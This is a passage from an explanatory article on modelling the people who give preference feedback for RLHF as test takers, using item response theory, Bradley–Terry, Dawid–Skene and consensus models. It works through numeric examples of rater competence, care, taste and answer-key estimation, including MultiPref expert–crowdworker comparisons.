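# Modeling human feedback givers as test takers with domain-specific abilities

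## How preference feedback is collected and how tests are modeled

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the company uses many thousands of these picks to guide further training. Examiners have long faced a similar problem. Many people answer many questions of varying difficulty, not everyone answers the same ones, and the examiner wants to know what each person can do. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has statistical models for this. Modeling feedback givers as test takers means applying those models to the people who judge AI responses, in the hope of learning who judges well and on which subjects.

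### From picks to rewards

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater, the person giving feedback, sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons largely because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They fit a reward model to these picks, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced so that it produces a single number, the reward, which represents the quality of a response. In the last stage, they adjust the original language model so that its responses receive higher rewards.

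Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The rater picked GPT-4's response. A rater who follows South African politics would pick it because it is right, since Zuma left office in 2018. But it is also longer and more cautious, and a rater who didn't know who the president was could have picked it for either of those reasons, leaving the same choice on record.

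Developers turn picks into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). It remains the most common basis for reward models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

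The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding five points to every reward leaves it unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where the scale's zero is.

Maximum likelihood fitting adjusts the rewards to make the raters' picks as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, which gives a pick of A a probability of 0.73 and a pick of B a probability of 0.27. A rater who picks A adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, while a rater who picks B adds −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The gradient with respect to the gap between the rewards is also larger for a pick of B, with a magnitude of 0.73 compared with 0.27 for a pick of A. A mistaken label on a comparison that the reward model already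 ranks correctly therefore moves the rewards more than a correct label would.

The formula has no term for the person who made the pick. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did make some allowance for human error. Their raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Because people still make mistakes when the difference is obvious, the researchers assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, the same for every rater and every pair of clips. This caps the chance of picking the better clip at 95%, however much better it is.

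*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, used feedback from about 40 contractors. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers thought this quite high for such a complex task, but two raters still differed on more than a quarter of judgments. The loss function weights every comparison from a prompt equally, no matter who made it. Some later projects have collected finer judgments, such as how much better one response is on an eight-point scale. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone still reduces these to one chosen and one rejected response before training.

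Standard practice pools all raters' picks as though one person had made them. Liu and colleagues observe that this "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", although raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and the same rater may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) write the pooled probability of a pick as the simple average of the raters' separate probabilities. If half the raters know the subject and pick A 90% of the time, while the other half cannot tell the responses apart and pick A 50% of the time, the pool picks A 70% of the time. Pooling therefore reduces the implied reward gap from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the knowledgeable raters alone to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

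Worse, the 70% has other possible causes. All the raters might know the subject well, with 70% preferring A's style and 30% preferring B's. Or 40% might read carefully and always pick A while the other 60% click at random. A reward model trained only on the pooled picks would be the same in each case.

Averaging can also produce a pattern that no set of rewards reproduces. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the pool prefers response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1, by two to one each time. To match this, each response's reward would have to exceed the next one's by ln 2. The three differences would then add up to 3 ln 2, but differences around a loop must add up to zero.

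### Three models of a test

Examiners do not pool test takers, because a test is meant to tell them apart. Their main tool is item response theory, a family of models for the chance that a given person answers a given question, or item, correctly. Large international assessments such as PISA rely on it (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*). In the invented table below, 1 marks a right answer, 0 a wrong one, and a dash an item the person never received.

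| Test taker | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 of 2 |
| Carla | – | – | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Eli | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |

Ben has the highest share of correct answers, and Carla ties with Eli. But Ben answered only the two easiest items, while Carla answered only the two hardest, on which Carla did as well as Ana and better than Eli. Raw scores are fair when everyone takes the same test, but raters seldom do, because each judges a different batch of comparisons. Item response theory accounts for these differences by estimating each person's ability and each item's difficulty together from the whole table.

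In the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, only the distance between ability θ and difficulty b counts:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b).

If Ana has an ability of 1 and item 4 has a difficulty of 2, then θ − b = −1, and her chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e) = 1/3.72 = 0.27. On an item of difficulty 1, her chance would be 0.5.

*Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) lists estimated difficulties for items that ask how two sentences relate. Recognizing that a little girl eating a sucker is a child eating candy has a difficulty of −2.74. Recognizing that people watching a tournament in a stadium are not sitting outside on the grass has a difficulty of 0.51. Under the Rasch formula, a person of ability 0 has a 94% chance of answering the candy item correctly and a 38% chance for the stadium item. The paper also shows that raw accuracy can mislead.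 A score of 96.5% on one set of easy items corresponded to an ability at about the 45th percentile, whereas 87.9% on another set corresponded to the 94th.

In the Rasch model, the ratio of two people's odds of answering an item correctly doesn't depend on the item's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains this property in detail. If Ana's ability is 1 and Dev's is −1, Ana's odds are e² ≈ 7.4 times Dev's on every item, so any set of items can be used to compare them. This property depends on the assumption that all items separate strong people from weak ones equally sharply.

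Allan Birnbaum's two-parameter model of 1968 drops that assumption by giving each item a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

If item 4 has a discrimination of 2, Ana's chance becomes σ(2 × (1 − 2)) = σ(−2) = 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12, while someone of ability 3 has a chance of 0.88. With a discrimination of 0.2, their chances would be 0.45 and 0.55, and the item would hardly separate them. When people of high ability do no better on an item than people of low ability, or do worse, the answer key, which defines the correct answer, may be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a 2025 study by Truong and colleagues that flagged questions in nine AI benchmarks whose answers were inconsistent with the rest of the test. Experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty.

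Birnbaum's three-parameter model adds a floor c, because people who know nothing still guess right some of the time:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

On a question with four options, c is about 0.25, and Ana's chance on item 4 rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.34. A comparison has only two options, so c is 0.5 and her chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56. Ana is therefore more likely to be right than wrong even on an item that is much too hard for her, which makes a single correct pick weak evidence that a rater knew the answer.

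All these formulas share two assumptions that matter for raters. The first is local independence, which means that once a person's ability is fixed, success on one item gives no information about success on another. Comparisons that share a prompt may violate this assumption. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that comparisons from a single ranking were so strongly correlated that the InstructGPT reward model overfitted when they were shuffled together as separate data points. The second assumption is that one number describes a person's ability on every item. The person with the higher ability then has the better chance of success on every item, so the formulas cannot represent someone who does better than another person on mathematics items but worse on coding items.

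### The rater as test taker or as instrument

The Bradley–Terry and Rasch models use the same formula, σ applied to a difference. Stanford AIMS Lab presents Bradley–Terry as a Rasch model in which a second competitor replaces the item. In preference feedback the competitors are responses, so both terms in the difference describe responses and neither describes the rater. Researchers have added the rater back to the model in two ways.

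One approach treats the rater as the test taker and the comparison as the item. In the Rasch formula, θ is then the rater's ability and b is the difficulty of the comparison, which may be high because the two responses are nearly equal in quality or because telling them apart takes specialist knowledge. Such a model estimates how well each rater judges. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) takes a similar approach to crowdsourced labels. It extends an older model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the accuracy of each rater but treats all items alike, by adding difficulty, discrimination and guessing for the items. The model infers the correct category from the labels, so an examiner doesn't have to supply it.

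A separate difficulty is that a preference may have no correct answer. *Comparisons vs. Preferences* (Andrich, 2002) contrasts asking people which of two cups of coffee is sweeter with asking which they like better. Only the question about sweetness has an answer a person could get wrong, because liking depends on how much sugar a person wants.

The alternative is to treat the response as the test taker and the rater as an instrument that measures it, perhaps with a bias. Here the standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre published in 1989 for scores on a scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. Its general form gives the log-odds that a response receives score k instead of the next lower score:

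log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k.

In this formula, θ is the quality of the response rather than a person's ability. The term δ measures how hard it is to score well on a criterion, such as coherence or factual accuracy, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to score k. The term ρ is the rater's severity, a tendency to give lower scores than other raters for the same quality. Take a response with θ = 1, a criterion with δ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.3. For a lenient rater with ρ = −0.5, the log-odds are 1, so a rater choosing between the two adjacent scores gives the higher one with probability 0.73. For a severe rater with ρ = 0.5, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.50. The practical meaning of severity depends on the scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the same formula for ratings of hate speech, where θ is the hatefulness of a comment and a severe rater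 is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

This kind of model instead estimates how good a response is after adjusting for who rated it. The adjustment can change conclusions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed 6,312 ratings that 15 raters gave to news summaries from 19 sources, including AI systems and human writers. By raw averages, a model called T5 scored highest among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. The new ranking calls for some caution because the researchers fitted a separate model for each source (a joint model proved impossible to estimate), and scales from separate fits may not be comparable.

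However, a rater's severity doesn't show how competent they are, since a harsh rater can order responses perfectly while a lenient one guesses. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard many-facet model assumes all raters are equally consistent, though later versions relax this. Severity also doesn't affect comparisons, because a rater who marks both responses down by the same amount still picks the same one. For these reasons, the following sections mainly treat the rater as the test taker.

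Modeling each rater with a single ability would not be enough. A rater who can check a proof may be unable to judge between two responses that disagree about a drug interaction, and an average over both abilities is little help in deciding whom to ask next. Psychometrics also has models that give each person several abilities, which could represent different domains (subjects or types of task). The question is whether such a model, fitted to raters' choices, can distinguish a rater's competence in each domain from unusual tastes or inattention.

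## What counts as a correct preference

Unlike examiners, who have an answer key before the test, developers who collect preference feedback usually don't know which response is better, which is why they ask people. To use a test model, they must choose a rule for which pick counts as correct. The model then treats picks that break the rule as signs of low ability, which is fair only if the rater made them through lack of competence.

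### Competence, taste, severity and care

Competence is how well a rater who is trying can tell which response has more of the quality in question. The ability parameter of a test model should measure only competence. Taste is what the rater values in a response. Severity changes a rater's scores but not their picks, so it doesn't affect the comparisons below. Care is the attention a rater gives to a comparison before choosing.

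Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child. Response A states the right dose in one dry sentence. Response B is warm and well organized, but its dose is ten times too high. A rater who lacks the competence to check the dose may pick B for its tone. A pharmacist could check it, but may also pick B after skimming carelessly. Both raters would be wrong, even if they prefer B's style, because the parent needs the right dose.

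Suppose the prompt asks for a poem about a harbor, and one response rhymes while the other is in free verse. Two careful, well-read people can pick differently without either making a mistake. A test model that marks one of them wrong treats a difference in taste as low ability. If the prompt had asked for a sonnet and one poem had only twelve lines, there would be a correct answer about which poem met that requirement, but still not about which was more moving.

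Code can be hard to judge. One program might have clear names, helpful comments and a bug that appears only when the input is empty, while another is clumsy but works. A rater who can't find the bug may prefer the faulty program because it looks tidy, and so be right less than half the time. The three-parameter model with a floor of 0.5 assumes that such a rater guesses at random. A skilled programmer in a hurry may also choose the faulty program, as may someone who has found the bug but prefers the readable program because the bug takes a minute to fix. The recorded preference is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show why the rater made the choice.

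*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models care as the probability η that a rater considers a comparison, and assumes that the rater otherwise picks at random. If a considered pick is correct with probability p, the rater is correct overall with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2. An expert with p = 0.95 who considers only half the comparisons is right 72.5% of the time, the same as a fully attentive rater with p = 0.725, so accuracy alone doesn't separate care from competence.

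Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice. A rater who chooses at random will repeat the earlier pick only half the time, while an attentive rater should mostly repeat it. This check needs no answer key and works even when raters have different tastes. But a rater who is consistently misled by tidy code also passes, so passing is weak evidence of competence.

### Where a key can come from

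The most direct way to establish a correct preference is to use a gold item, a comparison whose correct answer is known in advance. Developers can make one by changing a dose in a correct answer and pairing the altered version with the original, or by writing two programs and running tests on both. Gold items suit questions of fact, but they test competence only on the kinds of error that developers thought to plant.

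Expert labels can cover more comparisons, since an expert can judge any responses, but they also reflect the expert's taste. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, a rater agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cη)/2, where η is the share of comparisons on which the rater takes care. The value of c is near 1 if both have strong preferences in the same direction and near 0 if most comparisons are close calls. With c = 0.2, a rater who always takes care agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one who takes care on 80% of comparisons agrees 58% of the time. An expert would have to check a great many labels to tell these two raters apart.

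Later outcomes can also settle some questions, such as whether a program crashes in use. For preference data, developers care most about how well the trained model performs. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to assess a rater from the model's performance alone. The result arrives late, is noisy, and reflects the labels of many raters, often combined with AI-generated data.

The remaining source for an answer key is the raters themselves. If several people judge each comparison, their collective answer can serve as the key, and each person's agreement with it can measure their competence. Statisticians have known how to do this since the 1970s, although it sounds circular.

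### How consensus produces a key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated clinicians' error rates without knowing the true facts about the patients. Anesthetists read the forms of 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. As Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) explain in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the model assumes that every patient belongs to one true category. Each rater has an error table giving the chance of each rating for each true category. For comparisons, the true categories are "A is better" and "B is better".

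The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm estimates the key and the error tables in turn:

1. Start with a provisional key, such as the majority's pick on each comparison.
2. Score every rater against that key to obtain the error tables.
3. Use the tables to calculate how probable each answer is on each comparison.
4. Treat these probabilities as the new key and return to step 2, until the numbers stop changing.

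Suppose step 2 gives Rosa an accuracy of 90% and Sam and Tara 60% each, whichever response is better, and that A and B are equally likely to be better before we see any picks. Rosa then picks A, while Sam and Tara pick B. If A is better, the chance of these three picks is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, so the model labels A as correct even though the majority picked B.

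Anthropologists face a similar problem when they question people about a culture they do not know. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, developed a model for this situation. It assumes that a single key applies to everyone, that people's answers are independent once the key is fixed, and that all questions are equally hard. Each person knows an answer with probability D and otherwise guesses, so someone with D = 0.8 and no bias toward either answer is right 90% of the time. After estimating D from how often people agree with one another, the researchers add up the votes for each answer, giving each person the weight

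ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)).

Rosa's weight is ln 9 = 2.20. Sam and Tara each have D = 0.2 and a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41, for a combined weight of 0.81, so A wins again.

The method works well on general knowledge. Batchelder and Romney report a trial in which 41 undergraduates answered 40 true-or-false questions. The model wasn't given the answer key but reconstructed it accurately from the students' responses. Its estimates of each student's competence also correlated highly with estimates based on the real key.

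Those questions had right answers, though. For subjective questions, Batchelder and Romney point to other methods, which sort people into groups and describe each group's opinions. They also offer a rough check on whether one answer key is enough, which is whether a single factor accounts for most of the pattern of agreement between people. This check might detect two camps with different tastes in poetry, but it could miss a misconception that the whole group shares.

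Agreement among raters also can't show whether the answer key is correct or exactly reversed. Reversing every answer in the key and subtracting each rater's accuracy from 100%, so that 90% becomes 10%, leaves the observed picks exactly as probable as before. Batchelder and Romney suggest choosing the version in which most people do better than chance. The software of Pullin and colleagues makes a similar assumption by default, starting from a weak prior that each rater is right 60% of the time.

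### The case for treating raters as test takers

The argument for using such models on preference feedback has three premises: one of the two responses is better, raters are trying to pick it, and, given which response is better, one rater's error gives no information about another's. If all three hold and most raters do better than chance, agreement is evidence of competence.

**One response is better.** This premise can be partly tested with MultiPref, a public dataset with several labels for each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that it contains 10,461 comparisons based on 5,323 prompts, judged by 227 raters in all. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, judged each comparison. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports 41,844 labels in total and notes that raters also compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness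 and harmlessness. These extra judgments help separate taste from competence. A rater who marks A as more truthful but picks B overall has noticed a difference and given more weight to something else, while one who marks B as more truthful may have missed an error.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MultiPref had 189 raters and that raters preferred different responses on about 39% of its comparisons, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and similar ones from a second dataset, and classified the likely causes. They attribute over 75% of the disagreements at least partly to matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In MultiPref, length played a part in 38% of cases and errors in the responses in 14%.

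This is good evidence that many comparisons have no single correct answer. It is weaker evidence about why a particular rater chose one response, because the researchers inferred causes from the responses rather than from the raters' explanations. A rater who can't check two medical answers may pick the longer one because it looks thorough. The disagreement then appears to be about length, although the rater's lack of competence caused it.

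Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels may not express a preference at all, which would challenge the assumption that raters are trying to pick the better response. They draw on decades of survey research showing that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and others form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They found that one person in the PRISM dataset had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points when the two prompts had the same meaning but different wording. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

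Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and content of the prompt. They classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given the same response clearly different scores, and judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 a preference formed on the spot. Those proportions don't apply to labels in general, since the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. They also inferred the causes partly from the content, so they counted wildly different ratings of a greeting as showing no real preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues would treat the same kind of contradiction as a sign of carelessness.

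These results may also not apply to comparisons, because both datasets supplied scores. Someone whose severity changes from day to day can give a response 50 on Monday and 80 on Friday while always ranking it above the same alternative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses may be easier than answering the questions in older surveys, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their objection is strongest for contested matters such as political neutrality or harm.

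A rater with stable preferences may still be judging the wrong quality. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent and still disagree. Repeating comparisons won't reveal this difference in interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning analysis, which compares how groups respond to the same item, or interviews about how raters understand the instructions.

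Consensus models assume that raters' errors are independent, which fails when raters rely on the same misleading cue. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 58% of comparisons, and the majority is right on 78%. If all three simply pick the longer response, and the longer one is better 70% of the time, they always agree and the majority is right on only 70%. A consensus model would estimate their accuracy as near-perfect because they always agree. Adding more raters who use the same cue would increase the model's confidence without making the answer key more accurate.

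### When most raters are wrong

Consensus can fail even if one response really is better, every rater is trying to find it, and their errors are independent. Suppose four lay raters and one expert judge many pairs of programs like the one with the hidden bug. Good presentation misleads the lay raters, so each is right only 30% of the time, while the expert is right 95% of the time.

The majority is correct if the expert and at least two lay raters are right (probability 0.95 × 0.348 = 0.331), or if the expert is wrong and at least three lay raters are right (probability 0.05 × 0.084 = 0.004). The total is 33.5%, so the majority picks the wrong program about two times in three.

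A consensus model can do even worse. The lay raters agree with one another on 58% of comparisons, the same rate as if each were right 70% of the time, and they agree with the expert on only 32%. Under the rule that most people beat chance, the model estimates that the lay raters are right 70% of the time and the expert 5%. It therefore counts the expert's vote for one program as strong evidence for the other. The resulting answer key is right on fewer than 5% of comparisons, although the same weighting with the true accuracies would be right on 95%.

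If the lay raters do well in other subjects, a model fitted to all subjects together may infer most of the answer key correctly. But it may still underrate the expert in the one subject where only the expert is competent, which is where developers would most want to identify that person.

A little outside information is usually enough to show whether the answer key is reversed. With five gold items, the expert would get at least four right 98% of the time, while a given lay rater would do so only 3% of the time. Developers could instead name a trusted rater and require the model to assume that person does better than chance.

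However, somebody has to supply this information for every domain, and it is scarcest where few people know the answers. A rater trusted in medicine may be no help with code. Continuous checking also costs much more than a handful of gold items. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert must check to distinguish a fully careful rater from a less careful one. For three of the four datasets they examined, the number was roughly 100 to 500 per rater, even assuming the expert knows what share of people prefer each response. They point out that a company able to pay for this could hire the experts to do the labeling, but would then have to assess the experts.

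### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

Hiring experts and treating their labels as the answer key may not avoid the problem, because experts also disagree with each other. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison, so it can show how much the choice of pool matters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026) reports that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons. With only two people in each pool, a split leaves no majority, and the result depends on how the analyst breaks ties. Jha therefore based the main analysis on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6% of the total) where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

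The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons. The pools named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the remaining 14.4% one pool named a winner while the other called a tie. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous comparisons are probably easier than the rest. But the figure for the full dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for breaking ties, so the true rate is uncertain.

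The two pools' labels produced the same ranking of the six AI models that had written the responses. Averaging over thousands of comparisons canceled most of the disagreements, although Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that rankings of ten models would have differed. Reward models learn from individual labels, so matching rankings do not show that the two pools would train the same reward model.

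MultiPref has no independent answer key, so nothing in the study supports reading the 9.2% as the crowdworkers' error rate. A graduate degree doesn't guarantee that someone will spot a particular mistake. The experts may know more, or they may prefer more technical answers, and either pool may have taken less care.

Some of the disagreement would occur even if the pools were identical. Suppose there were no ties and all four raters independently picked the better response 80% of the time. When both pairs were unanimous, they would still pick opposite winners in 11% of cases, slightly more than Jha observed. There is some evidence of a systematic difference, since three AI judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. But an AI judge's opinion is not an answer key either, and Jha leaves the cause open. To find out which pool is more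 competent, researchers would need to have both pools judge gold items in each domain.

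## Models with one ability for each rater

The simplest way to model differences between raters is to give each rater a single number. Researchers have built several such models, and they call the number ability, competence, quality or reliability. The same value can mean different things in different models. If one response is three reward points better than the other, a rater with a value of 0.6 would pick the better response 59%, 77% or 86% of the time, depending on which of three published formulas is used.

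### What the number means in each model

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, wanted to combine labels for images from people whose expertise nobody had checked. Their model, GLAD, multiplies a rater's ability α by the easiness e of the image:

P(correct) = σ(αe).

A rater with an ability of 1 labels an image of easiness 2 correctly 88% of the time and one of easiness 0.1 only 52% of the time. A rater with an ability of 0 guesses on every image, and one with a negative ability is wrong more often than right, as a saboteur would be.

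The Boltzmann-rational model applies the same idea to comparisons, with the reward gap in place of easiness:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)).

If β is 1 for everyone, the Boltzmann-rational model is the Bradley–Terry model. If each response appears in only one comparison, the Boltzmann-rational model is close to GLAD, since the sign of the gap gives the correct answer and its size gives the easiness. When responses appear in several comparisons, it can predict how easy one comparison is from others, whereas GLAD estimates each easiness separately. For example, if A is one point better than B, and B is one point better than C, then A must be two points better than C, which determines how easy it is to compare A with C.

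Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, works differently. As Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, describe it, the model mixes the true ranking with its reverse:

P(A over B) = η σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) σ(r_B − r_A).

In effect, the rater forms an ordinary Bradley–Terry judgment and then reports the opposite with probability 1 − η. A rater who guesses at random has η = 0.5.

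Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) introduce a model called BBQ in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*. A rater in BBQ makes an informed judgment with probability q and otherwise picks at random, instead of reversing the judgment as in Crowd-BT. The two models have the same formula when q = 2η − 1, except that BBQ excludes raters who do worse than chance. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used this formula with q fixed at 0.9 for everyone, since they assumed a 10% chance of a random answer.

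For a comparison in which the better response leads by a gap d, the models compare as follows.

| Model | Chance of picking the better response | Value for a guesser | Accuracy when the gap is huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD | σ(αe) | α = 0 | 100% if α > 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | σ(βd) | β = 0 | 100% if β > 0 |
| Crowd-BT | η σ(d) + (1 − η) σ(−d) | η = 0.5 | η |
| BBQ | q σ(d) + (1 − q)/2 | q = 0 | (1 + q)/2 |

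The last column matters for distinguishing a rater's competence from their care. A rater who clicks at random on every fifth comparison makes mistakes even when one response is plainly absurd, which fits Crowd-BT and BBQ. A rater who pays attention but misses fine distinctions makes most mistakes on close comparisons, which fits the Boltzmann-rational model. But each formula has only one number per rater, so that number reflects both kinds of error whichever formula an analyst chooses. It also reflects the rater's taste. Someone who judges carefully by a standard unrelated to the fitted rewards gets a β near 0, as does someone who clicks at random, and someone with the opposite taste gets a negative β.

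### Why a hard comparison should approach a coin flip

Difficulty in an ordinary test is a property of the question, but in a comparison it depends largely on how small the reward gap is, because two responses of nearly equal quality are hard to tell apart. The rater's ability multiplies this gap, as this table for the Boltzmann-rational model shows.

| | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 56% | 73% |
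| β = 2 | 73% | 98% |

A rater with four times the ability does as well on a gap of 0.5 as the weaker rater does on a gap of 2. As the gap shrinks to zero, both raters' accuracy approaches 50% because there is less difference to detect.

The Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability instead. For a rater of ability 0 and a comparison of difficulty 3, it gives a probability of σ(−3), or 5%, that the rater answers correctly. That is reasonable for an open-ended exam question, since people who don't know the answer rarely guess it. In a comparison, it would mean the rater picks the worse response 95% of the time, which takes as much discernment as picking the better one that often. Applying the Rasch model to comparisons therefore requires a guessing floor of 0.5, which raises the 5% to 52%.

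Multiplication has its own drawback, because a large gap can still be hard to see. In the earlier example of two chatbot answers about a child's medicine, one answer gives ten times the right dose. If the true gap is 3, the formula predicts that raters with β = 0.5 will pick the safe answer 82% of the time. If they actually split evenly because they can't check the dose, the model can fit their choices only with a gap close to zero or an ability of zero. If these raters do well on other subjects, the fit will favor a gap close to zero, and the two answers will receive nearly equal rewards.

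The multiplied form also cannot represent a comparison that misleads ordinary raters but not experts. It puts every rater with a positive β on the same side of 50%, so if most raters prefer the tidy program with the hidden bug, the fitted gap changes sign and the experts appear wrong. The Rasch formula can represent this case because it allows accuracy below chance. At difficulty 0, a rater of ability −1 is right 27% of the time and one of ability 3 is right 95% of the time. Allowing accuracy below chance is therefore useful when one response is deceptive, though it is a fault when the two responses are nearly equal.

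### Testing a model with difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Han and colleagues still subtract item difficulty from rater ability, and they add the guessing floor. Their full model is the three-parameter formula from testing, except that each rater has two abilities, one for items whose true label is positive and one for items whose true label is negative. For example, a dentist may be good at spotting decay but poor at recognizing healthy teeth. For preferences, where "A" and "B" are arbitrary names, they recommend a single ability.

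They also prevent the answer key from flipping by requiring every rater to be informative. A rater who is right on 60% of both positive and negative items meets this requirement, but one who is right on 40% of positive items and 60% of negative ones doesn't, because that rater says "positive" 40% of the time regardless of the truth. Han and colleagues advise against this constraint when the data include both honest and adversarial raters. The Boltzmann-rational model can represent adversarial raters with a negative β.

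To see which features of the model matter, the researchers fitted 18 versions of it to two datasets. In one, five dentists had each judged about 4,000 X-rays for early decay. In the other, nearly 200 crowdworkers had each judged some of about 3,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence implied the other. The researchers used each fitted model to simulate new ratings and checked whether the counts of positive votes per rater and per item resembled the real ones.

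On the X-rays, only three versions passed, and all three included item difficulty. The Dawid–Skene model, which has no difficulty term, failed because it predicted that the dentists would split on more X-rays than they actually did. On the sentence pairs, no version reproduced the item counts well.

The evidence for a guessing parameter is weaker. Adding it to the version with difficulty and discrimination slightly improved predictions of held-out X-ray ratings but made the simulated item counts less realistic. It made predictions worse on the sentence pairs.

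The versions with a single ability per rater, which suit comparisons, failed the item check on both datasets. This may be only weak evidence about how well they fit preference data. The dentists varied widely in how readily they diagnosed decay, and a single ability can't represent that tendency. The nearest equivalent in comparisons is a habit of choosing whichever response appears first.

Crowd-BT gives a rater who always picks the left-hand item an η near 0.5, which effectively discards all of that person's answers. Bugakova and colleagues' alternative, FactorBT, assumes that a rater sometimes follows the Bradley–Terry model and at other times reacts to known features of the task, such as screen position. It can therefore use the unbiased judgments of someone who defaults to the left-hand item only when tired. However, the analyst must list these features, and they must have no bearing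 on the right answer. Screen position meets this condition, but the length of a chatbot's response may not, since some people have good reasons to want a longer answer.

### Estimating rewards and abilities together

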